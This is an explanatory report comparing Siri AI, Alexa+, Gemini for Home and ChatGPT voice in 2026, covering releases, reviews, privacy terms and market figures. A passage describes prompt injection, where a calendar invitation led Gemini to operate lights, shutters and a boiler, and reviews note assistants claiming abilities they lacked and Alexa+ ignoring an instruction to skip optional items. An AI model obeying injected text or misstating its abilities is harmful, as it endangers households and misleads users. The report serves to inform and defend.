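Siri AI also answers general questions with information from the web. A new Siri app saves conversations and syncs them across devices, so someone can start on a Mac and continue on a phone. People can still start by saying "Hey Siri", holding the side button, or swiping down from the top of the screen. In the camera app, they can point the phone at a restaurant bill and split it with friends.

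People now have less need for Siri's option to pass difficult questions to ChatGPT. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fortune that one of the most noticeable changes was that Siri answers such questions itself instead of handing them to ChatGPT or another service, as it used to.

### Why European iPhones don't have it

Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union, although Mac and Vision Pro owners there can use it. Apple also left out China while working through regulatory requirements.

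The European dispute is about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors. Apple argues that regulators' interpretation of the law would force the company to let any other assistant read users' private data and control their apps as soon as Siri AI was available. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let competing assistants use the same functions safely. It had proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

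Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that nothing in the law stopped it from introducing new products, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. He said Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its duty to work with competitors, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

The two sides seem to be describing the same proposal. Regnier is right that Apple could have released Siri AI if it had accepted the obligations that came with it. Apple's security concern is also reasonable, since an assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do serious damage if someone hijacked it. But the proposal would also have given Siri a head start of up to a year and a half over Alexa+ and ChatGPT, which have much less access to an iPhone, and the law's purpose is to prevent that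 kind of advantage.

Cook held talks with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, around the end of June, and the tone became friendlier, judging by iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026). The talks had produced no agreement by 13 October, when Apple said it was still looking for a way forward and gave no date, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). Apple's list of announcements to mid-November includes no European release of the new Siri on the iPhone.

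### Reviews of the beta

Developers could try Siri AI from the day Apple announced it. Apple had shown features in 2024 that it could not deliver, so Cult of Mac (2026) tested the new version against the company's demonstrations. The reviewer used it to ask about concert tickets, plan a themed party meal and compare files on a Mac, and concluded that Siri AI was "the real deal".

*Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, tested the new Siri with requests from the original Siri demonstration. According to the post, Siri in 2018 had mistaken a question about local events for a request for news. The new version showed the blogger's weekend calendar and an event it had found in a marketing email, but he had to ask again to learn what the event was. When he said "Take me drunk I'm home", it gave him directions to his house.

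Reviewers who used Siri AI for longer found more faults. In *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of reviews from the summer, Federico Viticci says he spent his first weeks trying to use it in place of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then decided that this was the wrong comparison. He found it much better than the old Siri at typical Siri jobs, and it could set several timers from one command. But it often replied only that something had gone wrong, and sometimes a question that failed by voice worked when he typed it a few seconds later. It also claimed abilities it didn't have, as Alexa+ did in Pogue's tests.

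John Voorhees got good but unremarkable suggestions from Siri AI for a day trip to Chicago and could refine them with further questions. He noticed that its knowledge was two or three weeks out of date in places. Siri AI could play a song, but Apple had not given it access to most of the detailed information in the Music app.

Benjamin Mayo was more enthusiastic in *The New Siri AI*. He called Siri AI "reliably intelligent" and began using it for trivia questions because it was quicker to summon than ChatGPT. His main criticism was that it cannot operate the screen. If no app offers the action a person wants, Siri AI can often explain the steps, but the person has to carry them out. Agents such as Codex and Claude can move the mouse on a Mac until the job is done.

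That limit comes from a design choice. Actions that developers define in advance are more predictable than a model pressing an app's buttons, which is also why Amazon prefers direct connections to its partners. But users have to wait for each developer to add the actions.

### Pogue's 125 requests

David Pogue had used the beta all summer. In the week of the release, he gave the finished version 125 requests, such as asking for his driver's licence number and which people were waiting for something from him. He called Siri AI a "life changer" that could replace most of his Google searches. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell agreed that it "really works" and described surprising successes and a few failures. He thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including its own Health app.

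Pogue's list also gave Christoffel other things to try with Siri, as he describes in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (2026). After years of disappointment, he had been using it only for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car. Snell also had trouble remembering that Siri was now worth asking.

This trial is not directly comparable with Pogue's less successful test of Alexa+. The borrowed Echo had to connect to his speakers, thermostats and subscriptions, while the Siri trial took place largely on a phone that already held years of his emails and notes. Pogue was also a sympathetic judge of Siri, since he calls himself a "Mac nut" and had grown steadily more excited over the summer.

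Pogue (2026) followed with *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, a log of 24 hours of ordinary use that better shows what the assistant is good for. He deliberately chose a hectic day. While packing for a trip, he asked his watch what time his flight left. At the hotel desk, with people waiting behind him, he asked for his loyalty number and got it at once. Siri AI correctly added the two legs of a drive to Providence with a stop in Middletown, for a total of 4 hours and 56 minutes. It also found an email from a colleague describing a job at CNN.

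Siri also made mistakes that day. It could not find a photo of him with Tim Cook, probably because he had never labelled Cook in his library, though it did find his pictures from Apple's headquarters. When he was hungry, it sent him to the closest food, a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

### Problems after the release

Other users also liked the searches but had trouble with simple commands. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, called Siri AI "really capable software" in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026). But it took several seconds to pause audio playing on his device, and he thought the old Siri had been at least a little faster.

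podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, kept notes through October. Siri AI needed only a second or two to find an email confirming a donation to the makers of an app, which the author wanted to mention in a video she was recording. On her long walks, when she relies on Siri to control podcasts and do other jobs without touching her phone, it had become "very hit or miss".

In November, Persaud still found inconsistent bugs in how and when the new Siri worked (*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, 2026). She considered it better than the old Siri but clearly still in a testing phase.

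These are individual accounts, mostly from professional Apple writers, but they closely match the complaints about Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Amazon, Google and Apple all made their assistants much better at open-ended questions, but some customers of each then found an everyday command slower or less reliable than before. A phone owner can tap the pause button instead of asking Siri. That is harder from across the kitchen, which matters because Apple's next step was to put Siri AI in the home.

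### HomeView and the HomePod mini

On 13 October 2026, Apple introduced HomeView, its first smart-home display. It costs $299 and has a 7-inch screen on a rounded base. There is also a wall-mounted version. Apple presented it as a device for entertainment and managing the home, much like Amazon's Echo Show. It went on sale in eight countries on 13 November with Siri AI in beta. Apple is not selling it in the EU because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there.

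Apple announced the HomePod mini 2 at the same event, but the speaker won't get Siri AI until a later software update, according to *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* (Herrera, 2026). Apple's *HomePod mini* page promotes the speaker's sound, including deeper bass, and the option to use several together around the house. Gurman reported that Apple held the speaker back for the new Siri. If so, Apple waited for months and still announced it before the software was ready.

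Existing HomePods keep the old Siri because they lack the processor and memory that Siri AI needs, Cult of Mac explained in August. They still play music and control the home. The new Apple TV had Siri AI from 13 November, and the previous model is due to get it with the tvOS 27.2 software update, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home*.

Apple also needed devices for the assistant to control. It worked with LG and Schneider Electric on a range that includes cameras, thermostats, a door lock and a video doorbell. iOS 27 can describe camera footage and let people search it, but only with iCloud+, which costs $9.99 a month for one camera and $59.99 for five. Google includes camera search in its $20 Premium Advanced plan, so Apple is cheaper for one camera and far more expensive for five, though Apple's plans also include online storage.

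Analysts disagreed about HomeView's chances. Sag saw an opportunity for Apple to restart products that had failed because "Siri was not good", but he warned that most people seemed unaware of the new Siri. The technology newsletter Stratechery questioned how many people would buy "expensive devices based on subpar AI".

Alexa+ and Gemini for Home run mainly on servers and work on many old speakers. This weakens the argument by Mohit Agrawal of Counterpoint Research that most speakers already in homes were "ripe for replacement" because they were cheap devices that could not run AI themselves. HomeView also costs about three times as much as Amazon's new Echo Dot or Google's new speaker, neither of which has a screen. Its most likely buyers are families who already keep their messages, photos and calendars on iPhones and want to ask about them from the kitchen.

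## What do these assistants mean for a household's privacy and security?

An assistant needs access to a family's email, calendar and devices to answer questions about them. The company behind it may then keep or use more information than the family expected, and the assistant may do something nobody in the house wanted.

Amazon and Google keep transcripts of what people say to their home assistants and, by default, use them to improve their models. Apple says its servers keep nothing, and it lets outside researchers check part of that claim. But protecting data on a server does not stop an assistant from acting on a misleading email or ordering the wrong thing.

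### What an assistant collects

Amazon says Alexa draws on customers' recordings, transcripts, notes, calendars, emails and attachments. If someone links an email account to Alexa+, Amazon stores details from the messages, such as contacts and upcoming events. Alexa may also receive a thermostat's new setting when someone changes it by hand. Echo devices with cameras notify Amazon's servers when they detect someone nearby.

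Some of this information goes to other companies. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes on details from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches. Developers can receive the text of a request but not the recording.

Anyone who uses a family's Echo may also be able to hear notes that someone else in the household has asked Alexa+ to remember, such as a plan for a surprise birthday present.

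Guests and children have little say in how these assistants handle their data. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated in May 2026, the account holder accepts the terms on behalf of everyone who uses Alexa under that account, including a babysitter who has probably never read them. Google says it does not train its AI models on the recordings or transcripts of guests it cannot identify, although it stores the transcripts temporarily to fix faults.

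### One request, from microphone to deletion

An Echo stores and sends no audio until it detects a wake word, such as "Alexa", according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. It then shows a blue light and sends Amazon the request, along with a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word. Amazon's servers check for the wake word again and stop processing the audio if they do not find it. This prevents some accidental recordings, such as when someone on television says "Alexa".

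Follow-Up Mode creates another chance of accidental recording. If someone asks Alexa a question and then speaks to a friend, Alexa may mistake the remark for a second request.

When a customer asks Alexa to set a reminder, Amazon converts the recording to text, sets the reminder, and saves the recording and transcript to the customer's account. The customer can play, read or delete them in the Alexa app. Amazon also uses customers' requests to train its models, and people review what it calls an "extremely small sample" of them. A reviewer might notice that Alexa gave the weather for Boston when the customer had asked about Austin.

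How long Amazon keeps the request depends on the customer's settings. Customers can have recordings and transcripts deleted 3 or 18 months after their last request in the same chat. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has handled the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in the chat. In 2019, Amazon told a US senator that it otherwise kept both until the customer deleted them, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. Customers still have to opt in to automatic deletion.

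Deleting a request to Alexa does not delete everything that came from it. If a customer deletes a request for a reminder about a clinic visit, Amazon keeps the reminder so that it can still go off, and the customer has to delete it separately. Amazon may also keep records of what Alexa did and what it learned about the customer. Deletion takes time, and until it is complete the data can still affect Alexa's answers. Amazon may keep any models it has already trained on the data.

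The most reliable way to prevent recording is the button that cuts power to the microphones, but then nobody can talk to the speaker.

### The setting Amazon removed in 2025

Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could turn on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With it on, the device converted most requests to text itself and sent Amazon only the words. Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that Amazon had emailed the setting's users to say it would end on 28 March. She wrote that Amazon was requiring cloud processing to expand Alexa's generative AI.

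Amazon has a technical reason to use the audio itself for Alexa+, since a transcript leaves out tone of voice. That reason is weaker for the original Alexa, but people who kept it lost the setting too. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* noted that the change applied whether or not people chose to use Alexa+.

The smart-home journalist Jennifer Pattison Tuohy told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that the removal of Alexa's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting "isn't actually that big a change", because Amazon had been receiving transcripts all along. Even with the setting on, Alexa also sent audio for calls, messages and announcements, according to an Amazon explanation quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*.

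The old setting never kept requests private from Amazon, but some owners had deliberately chosen not to share their recordings, which can reveal who is speaking, how they feel and what is happening in the background.

Amazon switched the affected devices to delete recordings after processing. Critics objected that this option also has a drawback. The Conversation (2025) reported that people who do not save recordings lose personalisation features, including voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is talking. A family can therefore lose the feature that distinguishes a parent from a child.

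The change also made these customers depend on Amazon to delete audio that had stayed on the device. Gizmodo thought Amazon's past handling of voice data was a reason not to trust it with more, and cited a settlement over children's recordings.

### Children's recordings

In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, accused Amazon of breaking a children's privacy law. According to EPIC (2023), a privacy group, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon had kept their recordings indefinitely. The FTC also said that Amazon had not fully kept its promise to let parents delete their children's information.

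Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept a permanent injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. That was about $31 for each child's profile. The conditions probably mattered more than the fine. Amazon had to delete children's inactive accounts and could no longer build or improve products with voice data that customers had told it to delete. Amazon replied that it had consulted the FTC about the children's service before launch and that parents could already control how long it kept recordings.

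Amazon now removes children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent opts out. It still uses children's recordings and transcripts to train its models. Alexa's voice ID sometimes fails to recognise a child, and Alexa then does not apply the parental controls. Turning on Amazon Kids for the whole device avoids this problem, although adults then get the children's version too.

Google is stricter about saving children's requests. For teenagers, it turns off the setting that saves them, and it does not let younger children turn the setting on.

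Recent court cases have also involved adults, and most are about accidental recordings by the older assistants. Apple agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a class action over Siri, and Google agreed a year later to pay $68 million in a similar case over Google Assistant. Both denied wrongdoing. In July 2025, a federal judge in Seattle allowed Alexa users to sue Amazon as a nationwide class.

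### Retention, training and advertising

The table compares the companies' main terms. The ChatGPT entries on storage and training describe OpenAI's policy in 2025, before it released GPT-Live.

| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | Siri AI | ChatGPT voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the company processes requests** | Amazon's servers | Google's servers | On the device, or in Private Cloud Compute | OpenAI's servers |
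| **How long it keeps them** | Until the customer deletes them or chooses a limit | 18 months by default | Not stored on Apple's AI servers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| **Use in training** | Yes | Yes, by default for adults | Not for requests sent to those servers | Transcripts by default, audio only with permission |
| **Use in advertising** | Yes | No | Not for requests sent to those servers | Yes, in US tests on the Free and Go plans |
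| **What people can turn off** | Saving recordings, their use in improving services, interest-based ads | Saved history and its use in training | Permission to use Google's cloud | Training and ad personalisation |

Google's defaults are better than Amazon's in two respects. Google automatically deletes requests after 18 months, and it saves audio only if the user separately agrees. Users can also shorten the 18 months to three, or turn off the history, after which Google keeps requests for up to 24 hours, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Amazon lets customers limit how it uses their recordings, but its FAQ describes no equivalent choice for transcripts.

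The clearest difference between the two is in advertising. Someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might later see ads for cleaning products.

Google does not use conversations with Gemini for Home to show ads, but if someone asks Gemini to play a song, the music service's own rules apply. With the older Google Assistant, Google may use the text of a question to choose ads. The forced upgrade to Gemini therefore gives families more privacy in this respect, even if they dislike the change.

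### Can outsiders check Apple's promise?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Siri requests that are too demanding for the device. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the personal data in these requests, and that outside experts can check this at any time. Conversations saved in the Siri app stay on the user's devices and in encrypted iCloud storage, according to a report carried by techyes.

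Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the server's software. The server provides a cryptographic fingerprint of the program it is running, and the phone looks for that fingerprint in a log that Apple can add to but cannot quietly rewrite. If the phone finds no match, it does not send the key the server needs to read the request. This makes it hard for Apple to secretly replace the software with a version that stores people's questions.

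Apple also designed the system to give its own staff no special access to a running server and to prevent an attacker from picking out one person's requests. Researchers can examine the published software and, since October 2024, run it in a test environment, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple says users can turn on a report that lists the requests their device has sent to the servers.

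These checks have limits. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that a server has to read a request to answer it, and that cryptography alone cannot make the server forget what it has read. Deletion therefore depends on the software working correctly. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) distinguishes between proving which program a server is running and proving what that program does. The fingerprint proves only which program is running, so users rely on experts to read the software and notice any flaw in what it does.

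Now that Apple uses Google's cloud, users have to trust more companies' hardware and software than when Apple ran everything itself, because the servers there rely on chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of that hardware, according to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For parts that could leak user data, it requires checks that rely on at least two independent suppliers, so an attacker who compromised only one should fail.

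Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If Apple's design works, Google has no readable requests to hand over. An order to change the system would be a harder case, although iPhones accept only software Apple has approved.

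Apple asks permission before sending data to Google's cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). In *Siri AI may be privacy-first*, a Tom's Guide writer accepted Apple's privacy measures but was still uneasy about how much Siri could look through. That unease is reasonable, because Private Cloud Compute limits what Apple can see but not what Siri can find on the phone.

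Apple still offers the strongest protection of the four for requests that leave the device. Researchers can test much of what Apple says about its servers, while Amazon's and Google's customers mostly have to trust what those companies say about theirs.

### Text that misleads an assistant

Older software stores or displays an email regardless of what it says. A language model reads the email and the user's request together as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. A stranger can therefore write a message that the model mistakes for an instruction from the user, which engineers call "prompt injection".

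The features that make Alexa+, Gemini and Siri AI more useful than their predecessors also make misreading a web page more dangerous. A chatbot that makes this mistake may give a bad summary, but an assistant that can also search private messages, send email and unlock a door could reveal information or let someone in.

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that text in a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home, including lights, window shutters and a boiler. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks.

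The researchers reported the attacks to Google before publishing, and Google added defences aimed at them. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The study predates Gemini for Home, so it does not show how vulnerable Google's current speakers are. But the underlying weakness is common to language models, and all four companies now connect their assistants to email or calendars.

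Companies can filter suspicious text and stop a model from taking certain actions after it has read something from a stranger. They can also require the user to approve anything serious, such as opening a lock. Approval works well only if the requests are rare, because a person who has to confirm every light switch will soon say yes without listening.

Families can reduce the risk by linking only the accounts and devices they need. An Echo used for music and timers does not need access to anyone's email, and Alexa cannot unlock a door by mistake if it has no control over the lock.

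### Mistaken purchases

A purchase can go wrong even without an attacker. Roose's nearly did when Alexa+ chose the wrong box grater. Amazon warns in its terms that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested". Amazon also turns on purchasing by default, and orders use the customer's usual card and address.

Customers can turn off voice purchasing or require a spoken code. The code helps stop visitors from ordering, but a child who hears a parent say it can repeat it. It also doesn't prevent an order for the wrong grater, because the parent would still give the code. To catch that mistake, the customer needs to hear or see the item, the seller and the price before agreeing.

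Amazon restricts voice purchases more tightly for children. It turns off voice purchasing in Amazon Kids and, by default, asks a parent to approve each Amazon purchase made by voice through a children's skill. These protections do not cover a child using the adult version of Alexa.

Customers can return most physical goods under Amazon's ordinary policy. Sales of digital content are normally final, but Amazon refunds accidental purchases if the customer asks within seven days. When a customer orders a pizza or a taxi from another company, that company's refund policy applies, and if the customer gave it a card directly, Amazon's voice purchasing settings may not apply. A mistaken dinner order is therefore harder to undo than a mistaken purchase of physical goods from Amazon, so it deserves a closer check before anyone approves it.

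## How do the four assistants compare?

When Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, none of its main rivals had released a rebuilt home assistant to the general public. Google was still inviting people into a preview, Apple's speakers ran the old Siri, and OpenAI had no speaker. By early December, Google and Apple had closed much of the gap.

| | Assistant | 4 February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
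|---|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | Alexa+ | Everyone in the US | About a dozen countries, several of them in preview |
| | Gemini for Home | US preview, by invitation | Still a preview, in at least 20 countries |
| | ChatGPT voice | Generally available | Generally available, with a new voice model |
| | Siri AI | Not released | Beta, on recent Apple devices; not on EU iPhones or in China |
| **Home hardware** | Alexa+ | Most Echos, and Fire TV | The same, plus a new Echo range |
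| | Gemini for Home | Existing Google speakers and displays | The same, plus a new $99.99 speaker |
| | ChatGPT voice | None | None |
| | Siri AI | None | HomeView and Apple TV, but no HomePod yet |
| **Price of full use** | Alexa+ | Nothing beyond Prime, or $19.99 a month | The same |
| | Gemini for Home | $20 a month; basic version free | The same |
| | ChatGPT voice | $20 a month for Plus | $20 for three hours a day, $200 for no limit |
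| | Siri AI | Not on sale | Free on a compatible device; some extras need iCloud+ |
| **Ability to act** | Alexa+ | Home devices, calendars, Amazon orders, rides, restaurant tables | The same, plus Grubhub and more partners |
| | Gemini for Home | Home devices, calendars, lists, music | The same, plus actions triggered by what a camera sees |
| | ChatGPT voice | Connected apps such as Expedia, in text; no home controls | Calendar and email by voice, errands through Dots; no home controls |
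| | Siri AI | Old Siri only: timers, music, home controls | Searches of personal data, and actions inside apps |

Amazon's lead over Google on home speakers lasted about four months, until most owners of Google speakers could get Gemini for Home without an invitation. Google still calls it a preview, though that label now reflects its quality more than its availability.

Apple took longer. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article on the company's January agreement with Google, predicted the first results in spring 2026. If Apple had met that date, Amazon would have been only a few months ahead. Instead, Amazon was seven months ahead of the new Siri on the iPhone and nine months ahead on a home display.

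Amazon still has two advantages in the kitchen. Prime members pay nothing extra for long conversations, and Alexa+ offers the widest choice of outside services for booking or ordering by voice on a household device. But Google's free version was already the better deal for people without Prime, and ChatGPT could already find flights that Alexa+ could not.

### Tests with the same requests

Most reviewers who have compared the assistants directly tested them as chatbots or on phones, so their results are a poor guide to which one is best at smart-home tasks such as dimming the lights.

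Tom's Guide's *I tested Gemini vs. Alexa+ with the same 5 prompts* comes closest to a direct comparison of Alexa+ and Gemini. Reviewer Amanda Caswell asked both assistants for a plan to cut household bills with $500, an explanation of a recent news story, a funny story about a mother and her children, advice for people new to AI, and help choosing among 12 tasks with three hours to work. Gemini won 3–2. Caswell found it better at structured advice and humour, and preferred Alexa+ for the news and the to-do list.

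Gemini's 3–2 win over Alexa+ was as close as a five-round contest can be. If each round were a coin toss, the score would be 3–2 either way 62.5% of the time. One of Alexa+'s wins is debatable. Caswell had asked for a major story from the past seven days, and Alexa+ explained "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from a plain description and had been discussed since 2025. If she had marked it down for this, Gemini would have won 4–1.

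Dan Grabham compared the Siri AI beta with Gemini in June, using ten questions, for Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*. Both solved the logic puzzles, and he gave Gemini a slight edge on reasoning. Several of the puzzles, such as the bat and ball that together cost $1.10, are so well known that they were probably in the models' training data.

When asked about a subway trip to Coney Island, Gemini gave the fare as $3.00 and linked to an official notice of the new price. Siri AI gave $2.90, apparently the old fare. Grabham did not mark this as a mistake, though this sort of error matters to someone using an assistant.

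Grabham then put the questions to ChatGPT for Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. ChatGPT also gave the fare as $2.90. It first said two trains would meet at 11:12, then worked out the correct time of 11:13 and 20 seconds. Grabham thought Siri's shorter answers were closer to what most people want. But the Siri answers he printed are identical to the earlier ones, including the next day's forecast for Sydney, so he seems to have reused them.

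In his test of Alexa+, Pogue asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 feet away. Alexa+ told him to walk, and changed its answer only when he pointed out that he would then have no car to wash. Siri, ChatGPT and Claude got it right. This is only one question, but Pogue found similar mistakes elsewhere, with Alexa+ giving fluent replies that missed the point of the request.

Tom's Guide's *I challenged Gemini Live vs ChatGPT in 5 voice challenges* compared the two assistants in spoken conversation. ChatGPT won, with better reasoning, memory and image analysis, although Gemini was more spontaneous and fun. This test is more relevant to long conversations than the typed tests are, but such results soon go out of date because both companies keep replacing their voice models.

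### Shopping with three assistants

In Tom's Guide's *I gave ChatGPT, Gemini, and Alexa the same school supply list*, Caswell also had ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa+ shop from her daughter's fourth-grade supply list. She told each to follow the teacher's quantities, choose reasonably priced products and skip anything optional.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | Walmart | Instacart | Amazon |
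| **Total** | $92.55 | About $60–$90 | $251.48 |
| **Skipped optional items** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Asked her to choose colours** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Speed** | Slowest | In between | Fastest |

Caswell named Gemini the winner on price. She gave only a price range for Gemini, so the saving over ChatGPT could be anywhere from less than $3 to more than $30.

The result for Alexa+ is much clearer. The tester told it to "skip anything optional", but it added headphones and a computer mouse to the cart. Ignoring that instruction makes it a worse shopper at any store. She had wanted Alexa+ to win, and her family uses it a great deal. Its total was $158.93 more than ChatGPT's, but each assistant used a different shop, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra items and how much from Amazon's prices.

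A month before the launch, Amazon's assistant was already closely tied to Amazon's store. *Alexa.com Is Here. Should You Actually Use It Instead of ChatGPT?* (Volvoikar, 2026) describes a test in which Volvoikar's colleague Sean Captain gave the Alexa website and ChatGPT the same handful of requests. Both wrote good summaries of an interview and of the life of Philip of Macedon. When he asked about electric radiators, Alexa recommended only products on Amazon, which he could order without leaving the page. ChatGPT linked to Walmart, Target, eBay and others but not to Amazon, although it said it could. For a trip to Istanbul, ChatGPT found current flight offers through Expedia, while Alexa could only suggest places to look.

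Neither assistant showed him the whole market, so someone who wants the cheapest radiator would have to ask both, at least while Amazon blocks other companies' agents from its store.

### Siri AI against Gemini on the phone

Dhruv Bhutani spent two days in June comparing the first developer beta of Siri AI on an iPhone 17 Pro with Gemini. He described six areas in Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (2026) and gave no overall score:

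| Area | Better assistant |
|---|---|
| **Finding personal information** | Siri AI, clearly |
| **Understanding the screen** | Even |
| **Writing in the user's style** | Gemini, slightly |
| **Following a conversation** | Even, though he preferred Siri's voice |
| **Making images** | Gemini, clearly |
| **Continuing on another device** | Gemini works on more devices |

In the first test, he asked each assistant to find a restaurant that someone had recommended in a text message, check whether it was open at the weekend, and arrange lunch. Siri AI found the message, looked up the opening hours and drafted an email. Gemini could not find the message, or a similar invitation he had emailed as a backup, and he spent five minutes going back and forth with it.

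He then asked both to plan his day. Siri AI picked out overdue tasks from a work email and reminded him to reply to an invitation. Gemini found nothing in his inbox, even though he had connected it. That looks like a fault in the connection to his account, the same kind of problem Alexa+ had in Pogue's house. It may therefore be weak evidence of how well Gemini's model would have handled the emails, although the cause makes no difference to a user who needs an answer.

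Gemini did better on writing partly because it could draw on years of Bhutani's work in Gmail and Google Drive, which he admitted made the comparison unfair. The restaurant test similarly favored Siri, since Apple controls the iPhone's Messages app.

Jason Cipriani used Siri AI through the summer and often asked Gemini the same questions. In TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, published a week before the release of iOS 27, he preferred Siri because it was simpler. He could swipe down, type and get an answer without choosing a model. On a Pixel 10 Pro XL, he had set the power button to start Gemini but still had to tap another button to turn on the microphone. He didn't count right and wrong answers, so his comparison covers ease of use but not accuracy.

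TechRadar's *I tested Siri against Gemini and Bixby in 25 challenges* is older but used a better method. The reviewer scripted each task and read the same words to an iPhone 15 Pro Max, a Pixel 8 Pro and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra. The old Siri did not win. A household would learn more from a similar scripted test of an Echo, a Google speaker and a HomeView, in a room with the same lamps and the same music account, than from any of the 2026 tests.

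### Who owns a smart speaker?

About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, according to a survey from 17 to 23 February reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds* (Coats, 2026) gives the exact figure as 35% of adults, although its headline refers to homes.

Surveys of households give a higher number. The market research firm Parks Associates found that half of US households with internet access own a smart speaker or display, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Both figures can be right. If every household were a couple sharing one speaker, and only the person who bought it told Pew they owned one, all households would have a speaker but only half of adults would report owning one. Parks also leaves out homes without internet access, which have less use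 for a smart speaker.

Parks had reported 51% the previous autumn, so the Alexa+ launch does not seem to have brought speakers into many homes that lacked one.

The best independent figures by company measure different things:

| | Amazon | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of speaker owners who have the brand, 2024** | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| **Share of recent speaker purchases, reported October 2025** | 60% | 18% | 8% |
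| **Share of recent display purchases, reported August 2026** | 78% | Not given | Not given |
| **Internet households with any of the company's devices** | 46% | 29% | 61% |

The first row comes from a Statista survey of US adults conducted between January and December 2024 and published in Voronoi's *Alexa, What's America's Favorite Smart Speaker?* (2025). The other rows use data from Parks Associates. The speaker purchase figures, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2025), cover people who had bought or received a speaker in the previous six months. The last row combines figures from Sellers' *Survey* and Parks Associates' *Survey*.

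Amazon is well ahead in speakers, but it was just as far ahead before Alexa+ was widely available. The 78% figure for displays is the only one from after the launch, and it predates Apple's HomeView.

Apple is a more serious rival than its 8% of speaker purchases suggests, because its devices are in more American homes than Amazon's (last row). Many of those devices, though, are iPhones too old for Siri AI. Google's 29% is low because Parks counts hardware by brand, so a Samsung phone running Google's software counts towards Samsung.

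ChatGPT doesn't appear in smart speaker surveys, but its potential audience is larger than that of the speakers. Parks Associates' *63% of US internet households use generative AI* (2026) puts use of chatbots and similar tools well above speaker ownership.

S&P Global predicts only marginal growth in smart speaker shipments up to 2030, according to *Smart Speaker Growth Flattens as Apple and AI Push Ahead* (Coats, 2026). TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* forecasts a 6% fall worldwide in 2026, partly because people keep their speakers longer and can use assistants on phones and televisions instead. If these forecasts are right, the companies will compete mainly for people who already own a speaker. That would favour Amazon and Google, whose new assistants run on old devices, over Apple and OpenAI, which have to sell new ones.

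### Why the companies' totals can't be ranked

Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Apple all have totals in the hundreds of millions or billions, but they count different things. For example, a couple might have an iPhone 14, an Android phone and three Echos, one of which sits unused in a drawer.

The Android owner and the iPhone owner both type questions to ChatGPT every week. The Android owner opens the Gemini app about once a month. The iPhone owner once asked Alexa for Shopping about a vacuum cleaner. They speak aloud only to the kitchen Echo, which they use every day.

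| What the total counts | Total | What this couple adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexa devices sold** | More than 600 million | 3 |
| **People who used Alexa for Shopping in a year** | More than 400 million | 1 |
| **People who used the Gemini app in a month** | More than 1 billion | 1 |
| **People who used ChatGPT in a week** | 1.2 billion | 2 |
| **Apple devices in use** | Billions | 1 |

From these totals, ChatGPT looks twice as popular with the couple as Gemini. Amazon's result is either three or one. The table doesn't show that Alexa is the only assistant they talk to.

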